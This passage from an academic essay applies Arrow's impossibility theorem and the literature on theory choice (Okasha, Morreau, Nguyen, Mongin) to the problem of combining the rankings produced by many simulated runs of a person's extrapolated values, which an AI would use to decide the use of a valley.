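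Others deny that science requires as much as Okasha assumes. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that a more nuanced account of scientific rationality avoids Okasha's conclusion. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn saw in theory choice.

Okasha prefers to avoid the impossibility by giving the rule more information than rankings, following the economist Amartya Sen. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists can often make the comparisons this requires. Where they can, many rules satisfy the remaining conditions, which Okasha points out brings back Kuhn's problem of choosing among many acceptable rules. Social choice theorists have found extra conditions that pick out a single rule, but Okasha doubts that they would be defensible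 for theories.

A designer who combines runs could face either problem. No rule is available if the designer has only rankings and keeps all of Arrow's conditions. Giving up a condition or collecting more information may make many rules available, and different rules may rank different uses of the valley first. The designer could then gerrymander the result by choosing among them.

### The exits Okasha finds weak

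Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when there are only two theories, and Kuhn's examples mostly involve two, such as earth-centred or sun-centred astronomy, oxygen or phlogiston, and classical mechanics or relativity. Majority voting among the criteria would then satisfy all the conditions. Okasha replies that ordinary science often has more than two options. Climate researchers compare numerous models. A correlation between two variables has at least three possible explanations, since either may cause the other or a third factor may cause both. A statistician who estimates a quantity between 0 and 1 chooses among infinitely many values. By 2015 he was willing to count binary choice as one part of the explanation of how scientists choose rationally, alongside richer information and restricted domains. Binary choice helps less with the valley, which an AI could use in many more than two ways.

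Another way to avoid the impossibility is to pick the best theory without ranking them all, since philosophers often ask only which theory to accept. Instead of a ranking, the rule would return a *choice function*, which gives the best theory or theories in any set. This is a weaker requirement, because every ranking determines a choice function but some choice functions don't correspond to any ranking. For example, a rule could count all three climate models as joint best, yet choose only A when just A and B are available.

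That rule has a defect. B is among the best of the three theories but not once C is removed, although nothing about A or B has changed. One could require that a theory chosen from a list remain chosen when other theories are removed. Okasha reports that results like Arrow's return once a choice function must meet certain reasonable consistency conditions, so he expects little from this way of avoiding the theorem.

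Okasha gives most attention to making accuracy a dictator. Empiricists hold that theories should be judged first by their fit to the data, and that criteria such as simplicity should matter, if at all, only between theories that fit equally well. Even under a dictator, the other criteria can still affect the ranking, because a dictator in Arrow's sense, unlike a *strong dictator*, does not impose its ties. A rule that ranks theories by accuracy, breaks ties by simplicity, and breaks any remaining ties by scope is a *serial dictatorship*. It satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, so someone who can accept a dictator escapes the theorem.

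Okasha cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin for the view that accuracy is an end in itself and the other criteria are means to it. But in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin names two ends, predictive accuracy and explanatory power. He argues that Copernicus's system explained facts that Ptolemy had to assume, such as why Venus and Mercury always accompany the sun across the sky. If science has two ends, the distinction between ends and means does not determine which of them should be the dictator in Arrow's sense.

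Even if accuracy comes first, someone must rank the other criteria, and Okasha sees no principled way to do it. In Kuhn's example, the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus were about equally accurate, so the next criterion would have decided between them. Consistency would have favored Ptolemy, while simplicity, measured by the number of circles, would have favored Copernicus.

Boyer-Kassem mentions a variant in which scientists rank theories by accuracy and break ties by weighing the remaining criteria together, so they don't have to put those criteria in order of priority. But if three or more theories tie and the rule uses only rankings, breaking the tie is itself a problem of Arrow's kind. If the tie-breaking must meet his conditions, one of the remaining criteria becomes a second dictator.

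Okasha's more important objection is that data contain noise. Suppose two quantities are related by a straight line, and a scientist takes ten measurements, each with a small error. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly, while the true line misses most of them slightly. A dictatorship of accuracy ranks the curve above the line, and because there is no tie, simplicity never counts. But the curve has fitted the errors along with the relationship, so it will probably predict the next measurement worse than the line would. Statisticians call this over-fitting, and Okasha thinks it gives even an empiricist a strong reason to reject a dictatorship of accuracy.

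### Voters, criteria and runs

Okasha does not discuss value extrapolation, so treating runs as he treats criteria extends his argument in a way he has not proposed or endorsed. The table compares the three cases and gives the justification each condition would need.

| | Voters | Criteria | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rankings order | Candidates or policies | Rival theories | Outcomes or policies, such as uses of the valley |
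| Who or what ranks | Each person | Each standard, such as accuracy or simplicity | The simulated person at the end of each run |
| Why the rankings differ | People want different things | The standards measure different qualities | Chance, the order of arguments, the starting model or the stopping point |
| Unrestricted domain | Voters may rank the candidates however they like | No known link between the standards excludes any profile | The designer must fix the rule before knowing how the runs end |
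| Weak Pareto | A collective choice should respect what everyone wants | A theory that is better in every respect is better overall | If every run agrees on a pair, no run gives a reason to reverse it |
| IIA | Opinions of a third candidate should not decide between two others | The comparison of two theories should not depend on a third | The AI can compare two options without trusting the runs' views of the rest |
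| Non-dictatorship | One person should not rule the others | Every standard on the list matters | One run's accidents should not settle the result |

Runs resemble voters more than criteria do in one basic respect. Every run estimates how Fred would rank the options after reflection, so two runs that order the valley and the farm differently contradict each other. When one theory is more accurate but less simple than another, the rankings by accuracy and by simplicity don't contradict each other, because both are true. Okasha admits that it sounds odd to give a criterion a preference order, but it is natural to give one to a simulated Fred.

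Runs are also interchangeable. If a designer makes a hundred runs with the same procedure and model of Fred, swapping the labels of Run 7 and Run 60 should not change the result. Social choice theorists call this requirement *anonymity*. Boyer-Kassem also requires it among criteria, but each criterion keeps its weight when the labels are swapped, so accuracy can still count for more than scope. Runs made the same way give no reason for unequal weights, which removes much of Kuhn's weighting problem. Arrow's problem remains, because a rule that treats all runs alike cannot have a dictator, so anonymity is a stronger requirement than non-dictatorship.

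The runs are not interchangeable when they come from different models or different definitions of extrapolation. If ninety runs use a rough model of Fred and ten use a detailed one, counting them equally gives the rough model nine times the influence, so the designer has unintentionally weighted the models. Okasha's method of splitting ambiguous criteria has the same side effect. Under a majority rule, splitting simplicity into two criteria could give it two votes instead of one.

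The comparison is weaker when we ask why each ranking should count. A scientist who values both simplicity and accuracy has to trade one against the other even with perfect information. Two runs may differ only by chance, in which case there is no need to compromise between them, and the task is more like estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. Runs are also less independent than Kuhn's five criteria, which test a theory in different ways, because runs that share a starting model share its errors.

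Kuhn could allow several acceptable rules because different scientists can follow different ones. Some astronomers worked on Copernicus's system while others kept to Ptolemy's, so Kepler had a Copernican system to improve. An AI that must decide what to do with a single valley cannot follow both a rule that favors leaving it wild and a rule that favors building the town.

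## Unanimity and non-dictatorship when the voters are runs

Non-dictatorship matters among people because each person has a fair claim to be heard, but a run has no such claim. If the AI ignores Run 2, Fred loses nothing as long as the AI finds out what he would value in some other way. A simulation detailed enough to be a conscious person might have claims about how the designer treats it, but it would hardly have a right to decide the valley's future.

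The remaining objection to a rule that copies Run 1 is that it is arbitrary. If a hundred runs differ only by chance, the result depends on the accidents of Run 1, and the designer could just as easily have numbered the runs differently.

### The case for one privileged run

This complaint is weaker if the designer can do one run with a detailed model of Fred and several with rough models. The designer could always follow the detailed run and use the others only to break its ties. If the detailed run ties the wild valley (x) with the farm (y) and puts the town (z) last, while Run 2 ranks them z, y, x, the combined ranking is y, x, z. Run 2 breaks the tie between the valley and the farm, but the town stays last even though Run 2 ranks it first. This is a serial dictatorship, like the one that ranks theories by accuracy first, so non-dictatorship is the only condition the designer gives up.

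Whether it is worth letting the detailed run decide alone depends on how much better it is than the rough runs and how many of those there are. Suppose that an ideal extrapolation would put x and y in a definite order, that the detailed run has a 70% chance of finding that order and each rough run 60%, and that their errors are independent. With two rough runs, a majority of all three is right 69.6% of the time, so the detailed run alone does slightly better. With four rough runs the majority is right 71.7% of the time, and with a hundred, about 98%. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same reasoning.

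The assumption of independent errors matters most. If all the rough models miss Fred's attachment to the land, their errors don't cancel, and the detailed run may be a better guide than any number of them.

Even so, the argument is a reason to use the detailed model, not any particular run of it. If a second run of that model gives a different ranking, the two runs are equally well informed, so choosing between them is arbitrary. If the rankings agree, there is no need to choose. Picking a run at random would stop the designer from choosing a favorite, but it would still discard the other runs' rankings.

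A run can also be a dictator in Arrow's sense without having any special authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member with no opinions of his own, who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbor always form a majority, so Zelig always wins and meets the definition of a dictator.

Something similar could happen if a programming mistake gave Runs 1 and 2 the same random numbers, so that they always produced the same ranking. Majority voting among three runs would then always return that ranking, with Run 3 breaking any ties in it. Zelig's case is harmless because the procedure is still democratic, but the duplicated run is a fault because the designer has counted one simulation twice.

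### Anonymity

When runs are made in the same way, their numbers are only labels, so it is reasonable to require that swapping the labels not change the result. This condition, called anonymity, is stronger than non-dictatorship, and it means that the rule can use only the number of runs that ended in each ranking.

Anonymity excludes dictators whenever there are at least two runs. Suppose Run 1 is a dictator and ranks x above y, while Run 2 ranks y above x. The combined ranking must then put x above y. If the two runs swap rankings, the combined ranking must put y above x because Run 1 now does, but anonymity requires it to stay the same.

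A rule can avoid dictatorship without being anonymous. For example, a Borda count over four runs might double Run 1's points. If Run 1 ranks the options x, y, z and the others rank them y, x, z, then y gets 8 points and x gets 7, so Run 1 is not a dictator. If Runs 1 and 2 swap rankings, y gets 9 points and x gets 6, so the totals depend on which run holds which ranking. In other profiles, such a swap changes the order.

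When there are ten detailed runs and ninety rough ones, the argument for anonymity supports treating runs as interchangeable only within each kind, so the designer may give the detailed runs more weight. This weaker condition allows a dictator only if it is the only run of its kind, like the single detailed run above. Otherwise, swapping its ranking with that of another run of the same kind could change the result, which the condition forbids.

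### Whether agreement among runs should bind

Weak Pareto requires the combined ranking to put the farm above the wild valley if every run does. This requirement is open to doubt because the runs may share a modeling error.

Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model of Fred has a fault that makes every run favor the farm. If the model is sound, all the runs will agree on the right order, which is equally likely to favor either option. If all of a hundred runs favor the farm, the designer should raise the chance of a fault to about 18%, or 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45). Unanimity makes the fault more likely, but the farm is still probably the right choice, so a rule that reversed unanimous rankings would usually produce the wrong order. The designer would learn more by building a second model with a different method.

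The runs may also agree for incompatible reasons, which Philippe Mongin called *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. Some want the old way of life gone and expect the bridge to end it. Others love the old way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that their agreement is not a good enough reason for an international organization to fund the bridge.

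Fred's runs could agree in the same way. Suppose nobody knows whether a farm would draw settlers into the valley, and two runs end as follows.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a farm draws settlers | 80% | 20% |
| Value of a settled valley | 10 | 0 |
| Value of a quiet farm | 0 | 10 |
| Value of a wild valley | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of farming | 8 | 8 |

Both runs rank the farm above the wild valley, by 8 to 6. But given its values, Run 1 should prefer the farm only if the chance of settlers is above 60%, and Run 2 only if it is below 40%. No probability satisfies both conditions, so at least one run is mistaken in ranking the farm first. If the chance is 50%, both should prefer the wild valley.

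Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons. He argues that an observer needs reasons for a ranking and that other people's preferences alone are not reasons, so the observer must look at the reasons behind the preferences, which conflict in these cases. He concludes only that the agreement does not settle the ranking, not that the observer should reverse it.

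The argument is stronger for runs than for people, because a run's ranking counts only as evidence about Fred. The designer could record each run's beliefs and values separately and replace the beliefs with the AI's own forecast, which is probably better than a simulated Fred's. Disagreement about settlers also suggests that the extrapolation is unfinished, since part of its purpose was to give Fred more facts.

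Mongin considers limiting the Pareto principle to cases in which people agree on both probabilities and values, but he finds a counterexample to this too. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white. Each sees only their own ball and puts it back. Someone who draws white thinks the total number of white balls drawn is only 10% likely to be even, because the other person would have to draw white too. If both report that an even total is unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew white. The total is then two, so the observer should reject the judgment they share.

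Runs that have learned different facts about the valley could likewise agree on the wrong ranking. In Mongin's example the two people correct themselves once they hear each other's judgments, so a designer could let runs exchange their findings before they rank anything, but the runs would then no longer be independent.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows the consequences. Suppose both runs correctly predict that the farm will feed a nearby village and drive away the wolves. Run 1 values the food at 3 and the loss of the wolves at −1. Run 2 values the food at −1, because it would help the village grow, and the loss of the wolves at 3. Both give the farm a total of 2, against 0 for leaving the valley wild. Mongin would say the observer still has to decide which consequences are good.

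This case is less worrying for runs. If either run is right about Fred's values, he prefers the farm, and any weighted average of the two sets of values also gives the farm a total of 2. The farm loses only if Fred's real values include both runs' dislikes. Weak Pareto is therefore reasonable to require when the runs share the same accurate facts, but unsafe when their rankings mix values with different forecasts.

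Giving up weak Pareto entirely would do little to escape Arrow's theorem. The economist Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that the remaining conditions leave only dictatorships, rules that reverse one voter's strict preferences, a rule that ties everything, and rules that fix the order of some pair in advance.

### Choosing the number of runs

The designer chooses the number of runs, unlike the number of eligible voters in an election. If there is only one run, it is automatically a dictator. Arrow's theorem applies to any larger finite number. Noguchi (2010), in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, recounts Peter Fishburn's 1970 proof that Arrow's conditions are consistent when there are infinitely many voters.

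The construction begins by choosing which sets of runs will be decisive. The choice must meet four requirements:

- The set of all runs is decisive.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.
- The runs that two decisive sets have in common form a decisive set.
- If the runs are split into two groups, exactly one group is decisive.

Mathematicians call such a family of sets an *ultrafilter*. The rule puts x above y when the runs that do so form a decisive set, and otherwise ties them or puts y above x. The third requirement makes the result transitive. If one decisive set ranks x above y and another ranks y above z, the runs they share rank x above z and also form a decisive set. Majority voting fails this requirement because two majorities may share only one run.

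With finitely many runs, every ultrafilter makes some single run decisive, which is Arrow's theorem. With infinitely many runs, some ultrafilters make no finite set decisive, so no run is a dictator.

A designer can't use this escape. Under such a rule, changing the rankings from any finite number of runs, even the first million, never reverses a strict preference in the combined ranking. The ultrafilter is also hard to specify. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026), on the related problem of combining people's ways of sorting objects into categories, notes that a rule of this kind cannot be defined explicitly. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete example of a rule that meets Arrow's conditions in an infinite society, but computing its results takes an "oracle", a source of answers that no ordinary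 program could work out.

The rule also concentrates power. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, found that when a population can be divided into groups as small as one likes, no rule satisfying weak Pareto and IIA can set a minimum size for decisive groups. This follows from the fourth requirement. If the population is split into halves, one of them is decisive, and if that half is split again, one of the resulting quarters is decisive. After ten splits, less than a thousandth of the population decides every pair on which its members agree.

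Mihara proved in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (1997) that anonymity also fails. If the even-numbered runs rank x above y and the odd-numbered runs rank y above x, one of the two groups is decisive, so swapping their rankings reverses the result. The rule is anonymous only in the weak sense that permuting finitely many runs doesn't change the result.

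For a very large finite set of runs, the conditions still produce a dictator, though that one run is a smaller share of the whole as the set grows. *Social choice with infinite populations* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1997) uses a different framework, in which rules must be continuous, and constructs a rule for infinite populations as a limit of individual preferences. When the population is finite, this rule follows the last person. Applied to a million runs, it would let Run 1,000,000 alone decide what happens to the valley. The benefit of more runs is a more precise measure of how often each ranking occurs. A designer should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the tally looks right is a form of gerrymandering.

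### When the rankings belong to different people

If the profile contains the extrapolated rankings of Ada, Ben and Cleo, the fairness argument for non-dictatorship applies again. Ada's extrapolation may be the best informed, but that gives her no right to decide for Ben. The jury calculation doesn't justify letting her decide either, because Ben's ranking isn't an estimate of hers.

Anonymity now reflects people's equal standing rather than the irrelevance of labels, so it applies even if Ada's model is far more detailed than Ben's. It also limits how many runs of each person the designer can pool. Pooling 200 runs of Ada with 100 of Ben would give Ada twice as many votes as Ben. Combining each person's runs into a single ranking first avoids this. The number of people is finite and the designer doesn't choose it, so Fishburn's result could matter only if the AI had to count infinitely many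 future generations.

Unanimity among people can have an authority that unanimity among runs cannot. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, rejects the Pareto principle as "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to what is good. He would link preferences to what should come about, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good. On the democratic principle, a people may build a bridge they all want, even if their reasons conflict. Mongin also separates this principle from the Pareto principle, and doubts that spurious agreement is enough to call democratic sovereignty into question. But Ada, Ben and Cleo have not voted. The AI has predicted what they would want after reflection, so it is less clear that their agreement has the authority of a vote.

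Unlike Fred's runs, people have private matters, and this creates another conflict. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that weak Pareto and unrestricted domain are incompatible with giving each person the final say over even a few matters of their own. Suppose Ada and Ben each own a plot in the valley, and at most one cottage will be built. Ada would prefer no cottage, but if there must be one, she wants it on her plot, where she can keep it small. Ben wants a cottage, preferably on Ada's plot, which he thinks needs one more than his does.

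| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Top | No cottage | Cottage on Ada's plot |
| Middle | Cottage on Ada's plot | Cottage on Ben's plot |
| Bottom | Cottage on Ben's plot | No cottage |

If Ada decides about her own plot, building no cottage ranks above building one there. If Ben decides about his, building a cottage there ranks above building none. Both people rank a cottage on Ada's plot above one on Ben's, so weak Pareto requires the combined ranking to do the same, which completes a cycle. A designer who wants the AI to respect what people may decide for themselves would have to limit weak Pareto among people, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

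## Which combinations of rankings a set of runs can produce

Sen's cottage example produces a cycle only because Ada and Ben hold those particular rankings. If Ben preferred no cottage to one on his own plot, the cycle would disappear and building nothing would rank first. Arrow's theorem similarly depends on unrestricted domain, because the base example would be no obstacle if the runs could never produce it. The designer therefore needs to ask which profiles the runs could produce, and how much anyone can know about this before choosing the rule.

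### Criteria that could not have ranked the theories differently

When Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to scientific theories, he assumed that criteria such as accuracy and simplicity could rank the theories in any way. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objected that many of these rankings are impossible. Different data could reverse the order of two theories by accuracy, but their order by simplicity depends only on their content. For example, if Copernicus's system uses fewer circles than Ptolemy's, it would do so whatever astronomers observed.

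Morreau built a small model to show how few profiles can occur. Each theory in it is the set of possible worlds in which that theory is true. A theory fits the data better the closer its worlds are to the worlds that the data allow, and it is as complex as its simplest world. The model's seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so unrestricted domain for two criteria covers 47,293 × 47,293 = 2,236,627,849 profiles. But the model has only 511 possible sets of data and one ranking by simplicity, so at most 511 of those profiles can occur.

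Rankings by accuracy cannot vary without limit either. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola fits any data at least as well as the best line. Morreau sees no sense in requiring a rule to handle impossible rankings, such as one that places the best line above the best parabola for accuracy.

In his 2015 reply, Okasha accepted most of this and admitted he had overlooked it. Like Morreau, he rejected one way around it, treating x, y and z as labels that can stand for different theories on different occasions. But he denied that the smaller domain removes the threat. Since the late 1970s, social choice theorists have proved results like Arrow's for many domains that leave out some profiles. Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey those that apply to economic problems.

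A domain is *Arrow-consistent* if some rule on it meets weak Pareto, IIA and non-dictatorship and always returns a complete, transitive ranking. Morreau had shown that his domain was small, but not that it was Arrow-consistent. Okasha reduced the dispute to a case with two criteria, where one ranks the theories in a fixed way and the other can rank them in any way. He knew of no theorem that covered this case and called it an unresolved mathematical question.

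A footnote in the same article gives a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If neither criterion has ties, the domain is Arrow-consistent. But among any three theories there is at least one pair that a single criterion always decides, which Okasha considered undesirable, though not as bad as a dictatorship.

### One fixed ranking and the rest free

The question had been settled before the dispute began. Nguyen (2019) points out in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that a 2006 theorem by Sakai and Shimoji covers it. Under that theorem, a domain with one fixed ranking is Arrow-consistent, provided that the ranking does not tie everything.

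Nguyen also gives an explicit rule. Suppose the designer has already executed Run 1, which ranked the wild valley (x) first, the farm (y) second and the town (z) third, and must now choose a rule for combining it with later runs. Nguyen's rule splits this ranking into an upper block containing x and a lower block containing y and z. Run 1 determines the order of the blocks, so the wild valley always comes first. Run 2 determines the order within the lower block, so the farm ranks above the town if Run 2 ranks it higher.

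This rule meets every remaining condition. Its output cannot cycle, because the wild valley is always on top and Run 2's ranking decides the order of the town and the farm. Weak Pareto and IIA hold because the rule orders each pair by copying one particular run's ranking of that pair. Run 1 is not a dictator, since the output puts the town above the farm whenever Run 2 does, even if Run 1 disagrees. Nor is Run 2, since the wild valley stays above the farm however Run 2 ranks them.

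The proof of Arrow's theorem fails here at the field expansion lemma. Run 2 is decisive for the town over the farm, and the lemma would make it decisive for the town over the wild valley too. That step requires a profile in which Run 1 ranks the farm first. Run 1 has already finished and ranked the wild valley first, so no such profile exists.

Arrow-consistency doesn't guarantee an attractive rule. Nguyen proves that when no run has ties, every rule that meets the conditions on such a domain lets the fixed ranking settle at least one pair. For any three alternatives, either the fixed ranking settles a pair among them or some other single run settles all three pairs. If a designer finished Run 1 early and then made a hundred more runs, Run 1 would settle at least one pair even if all hundred ranked that pair the other way, only because it finished first.

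Nguyen thinks such rules are unreasonable for combining people's preferences but may suit scientific theories. A rule could sort theories into blocks by simplicity, with the needlessly complicated ones at the bottom, and then rank the theories within each block by accuracy. This would keep a curve from ranking highly just because it fits the noise, although someone would still have to decide where one block ends and the next begins.

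A similar rule might suit the valley if the fixed ranking came from something other than a run. For example, a designer could rank the options by how easily people could later undo them. Leaving the valley wild would come first, regardless of how any simulation ended. That ranking could then form the blocks, and the runs could decide the order within each block. Nguyen mentions this kind of mixture, which combines an objective comparison of the options with the preferences of individuals.

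### Whether the runs could have ended differently

A program with no random inputs gives the same result every time it runs with the same settings. If the designer fixes Fred's model, the order of the arguments and the stopping point, Run 1 can end in only one ranking, just as two theories can have only one order by simplicity. A designer who wants different rankings must therefore change a setting from run to run. Once the designer has chosen the settings for every run, only one profile is possible.

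Morreau's argument would seem to exclude every profile except the one the runs would produce. But nobody can tell which profile that is without running the fifty-year simulations, whereas an astronomer can count the circles in two systems before any observations come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Arrow's reason for unrestricted domain as lack of prior knowledge. By that reasoning, the rule must still cover every profile that the designer cannot rule out, even if only one of them could ever occur.

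The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave another reason, which still applies when the rankings are known. Okasha reports Kolm's argument that justifying a choice requires saying what one would have chosen if the rankings had been different. If the AI farms the valley because 60 of 100 runs favored the farm, then a different count could have led to a different choice.

When the runs use random numbers, other profiles could have occurred, but the runs may still be unable to produce some rankings. Suppose Fred is so attached to the land that every run ranks the wild valley (x) above the town (z), whatever the random numbers. Without ties, that leaves three possible rankings: x, y, z; x, z, y; and y, x, z.

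Majority voting cannot cycle on these rankings if the number of runs is odd. Every run puts x above z, so a cycle would need one majority with z above y and another with y above x. Any two majorities share at least one run, and that run would have to rank z above x, which none does. So if the designer can be sure that all the runs will agree on one pair, those two options cannot form a cycle with any third. With more than three options, this argument requires such a pair in every set of three. These profiles are also single-peaked, a restriction with much wider use.

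The designer still has to know about the agreement before fixing the rule. Even if 300 trial runs all put the wild valley above the town, the next run could do the opposite, since a ranking that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 300. Restricting the domain requires a reason why the other rankings cannot occur, such as a feature of the procedure that excludes them.

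### Theorems that need only one profile

If only one profile is possible, IIA imposes no constraint, because it compares the results of two profiles. The economist Paul Samuelson used this point to defend an older approach to welfare economics against Arrow. He argued in 1967 that he needed a collective ranking for only one of the 2,197 profiles that three people can have over three alternatives.

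Several economists replied with impossibility theorems that use a single profile. Parks, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Kemp and Ng independently published the earliest in 1976. *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice* (Pollak, 1979) then gave Kemp and Ng's argument a cleaner form. *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) restates the result with two conditions in place of unrestricted domain and IIA.

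- *Single-profile neutrality* says that if every run orders x and y in the same way as it orders z and w, the combined ranking must also order x and y in the same way as z and w.
- The other condition requires the profile to be varied. For every possible way in which the runs could rank three items, the list must contain three alternatives that the runs do rank in that way.

Together with weak Pareto, these conditions imply that the combined ranking always agrees with the strict preferences of one run.

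Neutrality is the main reason that a rule for combining two runs must follow the same run wherever they disagree. For example, Run 1 ranks the options y, z, x and Run 2 ranks them x, y, z. Run 1 puts x below both y and z, and Run 2 puts x above both, so neutrality requires the rule to treat the pair y and x the same way as the pair z and x. The rule cannot tie both pairs, because y and z would then be level, and both runs rank y above z. It must therefore put x below both or above both. If it puts x below both, neutrality makes it follow Run 1 wherever the two runs disagree, and if it puts x above both, it must follow Run 2 in the same way.

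Samuelson complained in 1977 that the result "transparently follows" from neutrality, a condition he called gratuitous. The one run may also agree with the combined ranking by luck, as Hylland pointed out about dictators.

That reply doesn't help if the designer wants the runs to count equally. Suppose the rule depends only on how many runs favor each option in a pair, and applies the same standard to every pair. Let w be the fenced wild valley, which every run ranks just below the unfenced one.

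| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | y | z |
| Second | w | z | x |
| Third | y | x | w |
| Bottom | z | w | y |

Two of the three runs rank x above y, two rank y above z, and two rank z above x. The rule must treat these three pairs alike, so it can avoid a cycle only by ranking x, y and z as tied. Two of the three runs also rank w above y, so w must tie with y and therefore with x. But all three runs rank x above w, so the tie violates weak Pareto. This proof uses only one profile and no condition about dictators.

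Pollak's version requires more variety. Three runs can rank three items in 2,197 ways, but they rank any three alternatives, taken in a given order, in only one of those ways, so the list needs at least 15 alternatives. Ten runs would need more than 5,000. The valley's short list has far fewer than that, but an AI choosing among detailed plans would have more, since twenty independent yes-or-no decisions about the valley produce over a million plans.

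Morreau found that requiring neutrality also leads to impossibility on small domains like those he had used against Okasha. He extended his model to twelve theories in four groups of three. Simplicity ranks one group with no ties, one with a complete tie, one with a tie at the top and one with a tie at the bottom. Each group has thirteen sets of data, which let accuracy rank its theories in every possible way. The simplicity ranking never changes and there are only 52 sets of data, yet every pattern of two rankings over three theories appears somewhere. Morreau proved that no rule on such a domain satisfies weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and neutrality, where neutrality now applies across profiles as well as within them.

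Whether the rule for combining runs should be neutral depends on what the designer wants it to use besides the runs' rankings. A neutral rule can't require 80 runs out of 100 for a town, which would be hard to remove, and only 51 for a farm. Morreau describes a similar rule among people, who may demand a larger majority to overturn the status quo in extraordinary cases. For a single decision about land, the designer has good reason to want to set different thresholds.

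An AI might reuse one rule for millions of decisions, however, and the designer could not write a separate standard for every pair of options. Treating x and y as labels makes more sense here than it does for theories, because the rule must handle different options on different occasions. The designer could still let the standard depend on a general feature of the options, such as how hard they are to undo, which would violate neutrality in a deliberate and limited way.

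Field expansion has already shown that Arrow's own conditions leave little room for separate standards, and Fleurbaey and Mongin observe that the lemma amounts to a statement of neutrality. They conclude that the number of profiles was not the real issue between Samuelson and his critics. Samuelson said his one profile could be any of them, so he already needed a method that works for all of them. He rejected any requirement that the method's results for different profiles fit together. For a designer, too, showing that only one profile can occur settles little, and the important choice is whether to keep IIA.

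### How often majority voting would cycle

A rule must cover the base example if the designer can't exclude it, but the example might still be rare. The usual benchmark is that each run is equally likely to end in any of the six strict rankings of x, y and z, independently of the others. Three runs then have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. If the first run ranks x > y > z, a cycle requires the other two to rank y > z > x and z > x > y, in either order. Each of the first run's six possible rankings likewise allows two cyclic profiles, so 6 × 2 = 12 profiles cycle, or about 5.6%.

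More runs make cycles more likely under this assumption. A run that ranks x above y has a one-in-three chance of also ranking y above z, so any two of the margins for x over y, y over z, and z over x have a correlation of −1/3. For a very large number of runs, the margins approximately follow a normal distribution, and the chance that all three have the same sign, which produces a cycle, is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%.

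The risk of a majority cycle also rises with the number of options. The table gives the chance that no option beats every other option by a majority, which for three options equals the chance of a cycle.

| | Three runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Four options | 11.1% | 17.5% |

With four options, one can beat the other three while those three form a cycle, so the bottom row understates how often cycles occur.

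Runs of Fred's extrapolation should not behave like random rankings, because they all start from the same model of him. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of ending in x, y, z and a 6% chance of ending in each of the other five rankings. A majority vote over three runs then produces a cycle only about 1.6% of the time. With more runs, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero, because most runs will almost certainly share the ranking x, y, z, and majority voting then returns that ranking.

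A shared cause can also make cycles much more common. Suppose Fred ranks the options in the order he heard the case for each. To balance this effect, a designer might rotate the order, so that a third of the runs begin with the wild valley, a third with the farm and a third with the town. If the runs all follow the sequence x, y, z and differ only in where they start, they end in exactly the three rankings of the base example, and majority voting is certain to cycle. Shuffling the order completely would bring the chance of a cycle back to the benchmark, but the runs would then split almost evenly on every pair, and the result would show only that Fred is easily swayed.

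Trial runs could show which of these cases is more realistic. The designer could count how often each ranking occurs and use the counts to calculate how often a set of runs would produce a cycle. Running the trials on models of people other than Fred would avoid gerrymandering, but their runs may diverge more or less than his.

Even if cycles were very rare, majority voting would not satisfy Arrow's conditions. Suppose the designer uses majority voting and declares a three-way tie whenever it cycles. In the base example, the wild valley and the farm would then tie. If Run 2 had ranked the options y, x, z instead of y, z, x, there would be no cycle, and the wild valley would rank above the farm. The rule violates IIA because this result changes even though no run has changed its order of the valley and the farm. The frequency of cycles measures only how often the designer would need the tie.

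## Rankings that share a single dimension

A designer may know what structure the runs' rankings share without knowing any run's ranking. In the best-known case, the options lie along one line and each run ranks options lower the further they are from its favorite in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such runs never cycles, however much their favorites differ.

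### Single-peaked rankings

Suppose the line measures how much people would build in the valley, with the wild valley (x) at one end, the farm (y) in the middle and the town (z) at the other end. A run that ranks the wild valley or the town first must rank the farm second, because the farm is nearer to its first choice than the opposite end is. A run that ranks the farm first can rank the other two either way. Without ties, this leaves four of the six possible rankings: x, y, z; y, x, z; y, z, x; and z, y, x. The other two put the farm last.

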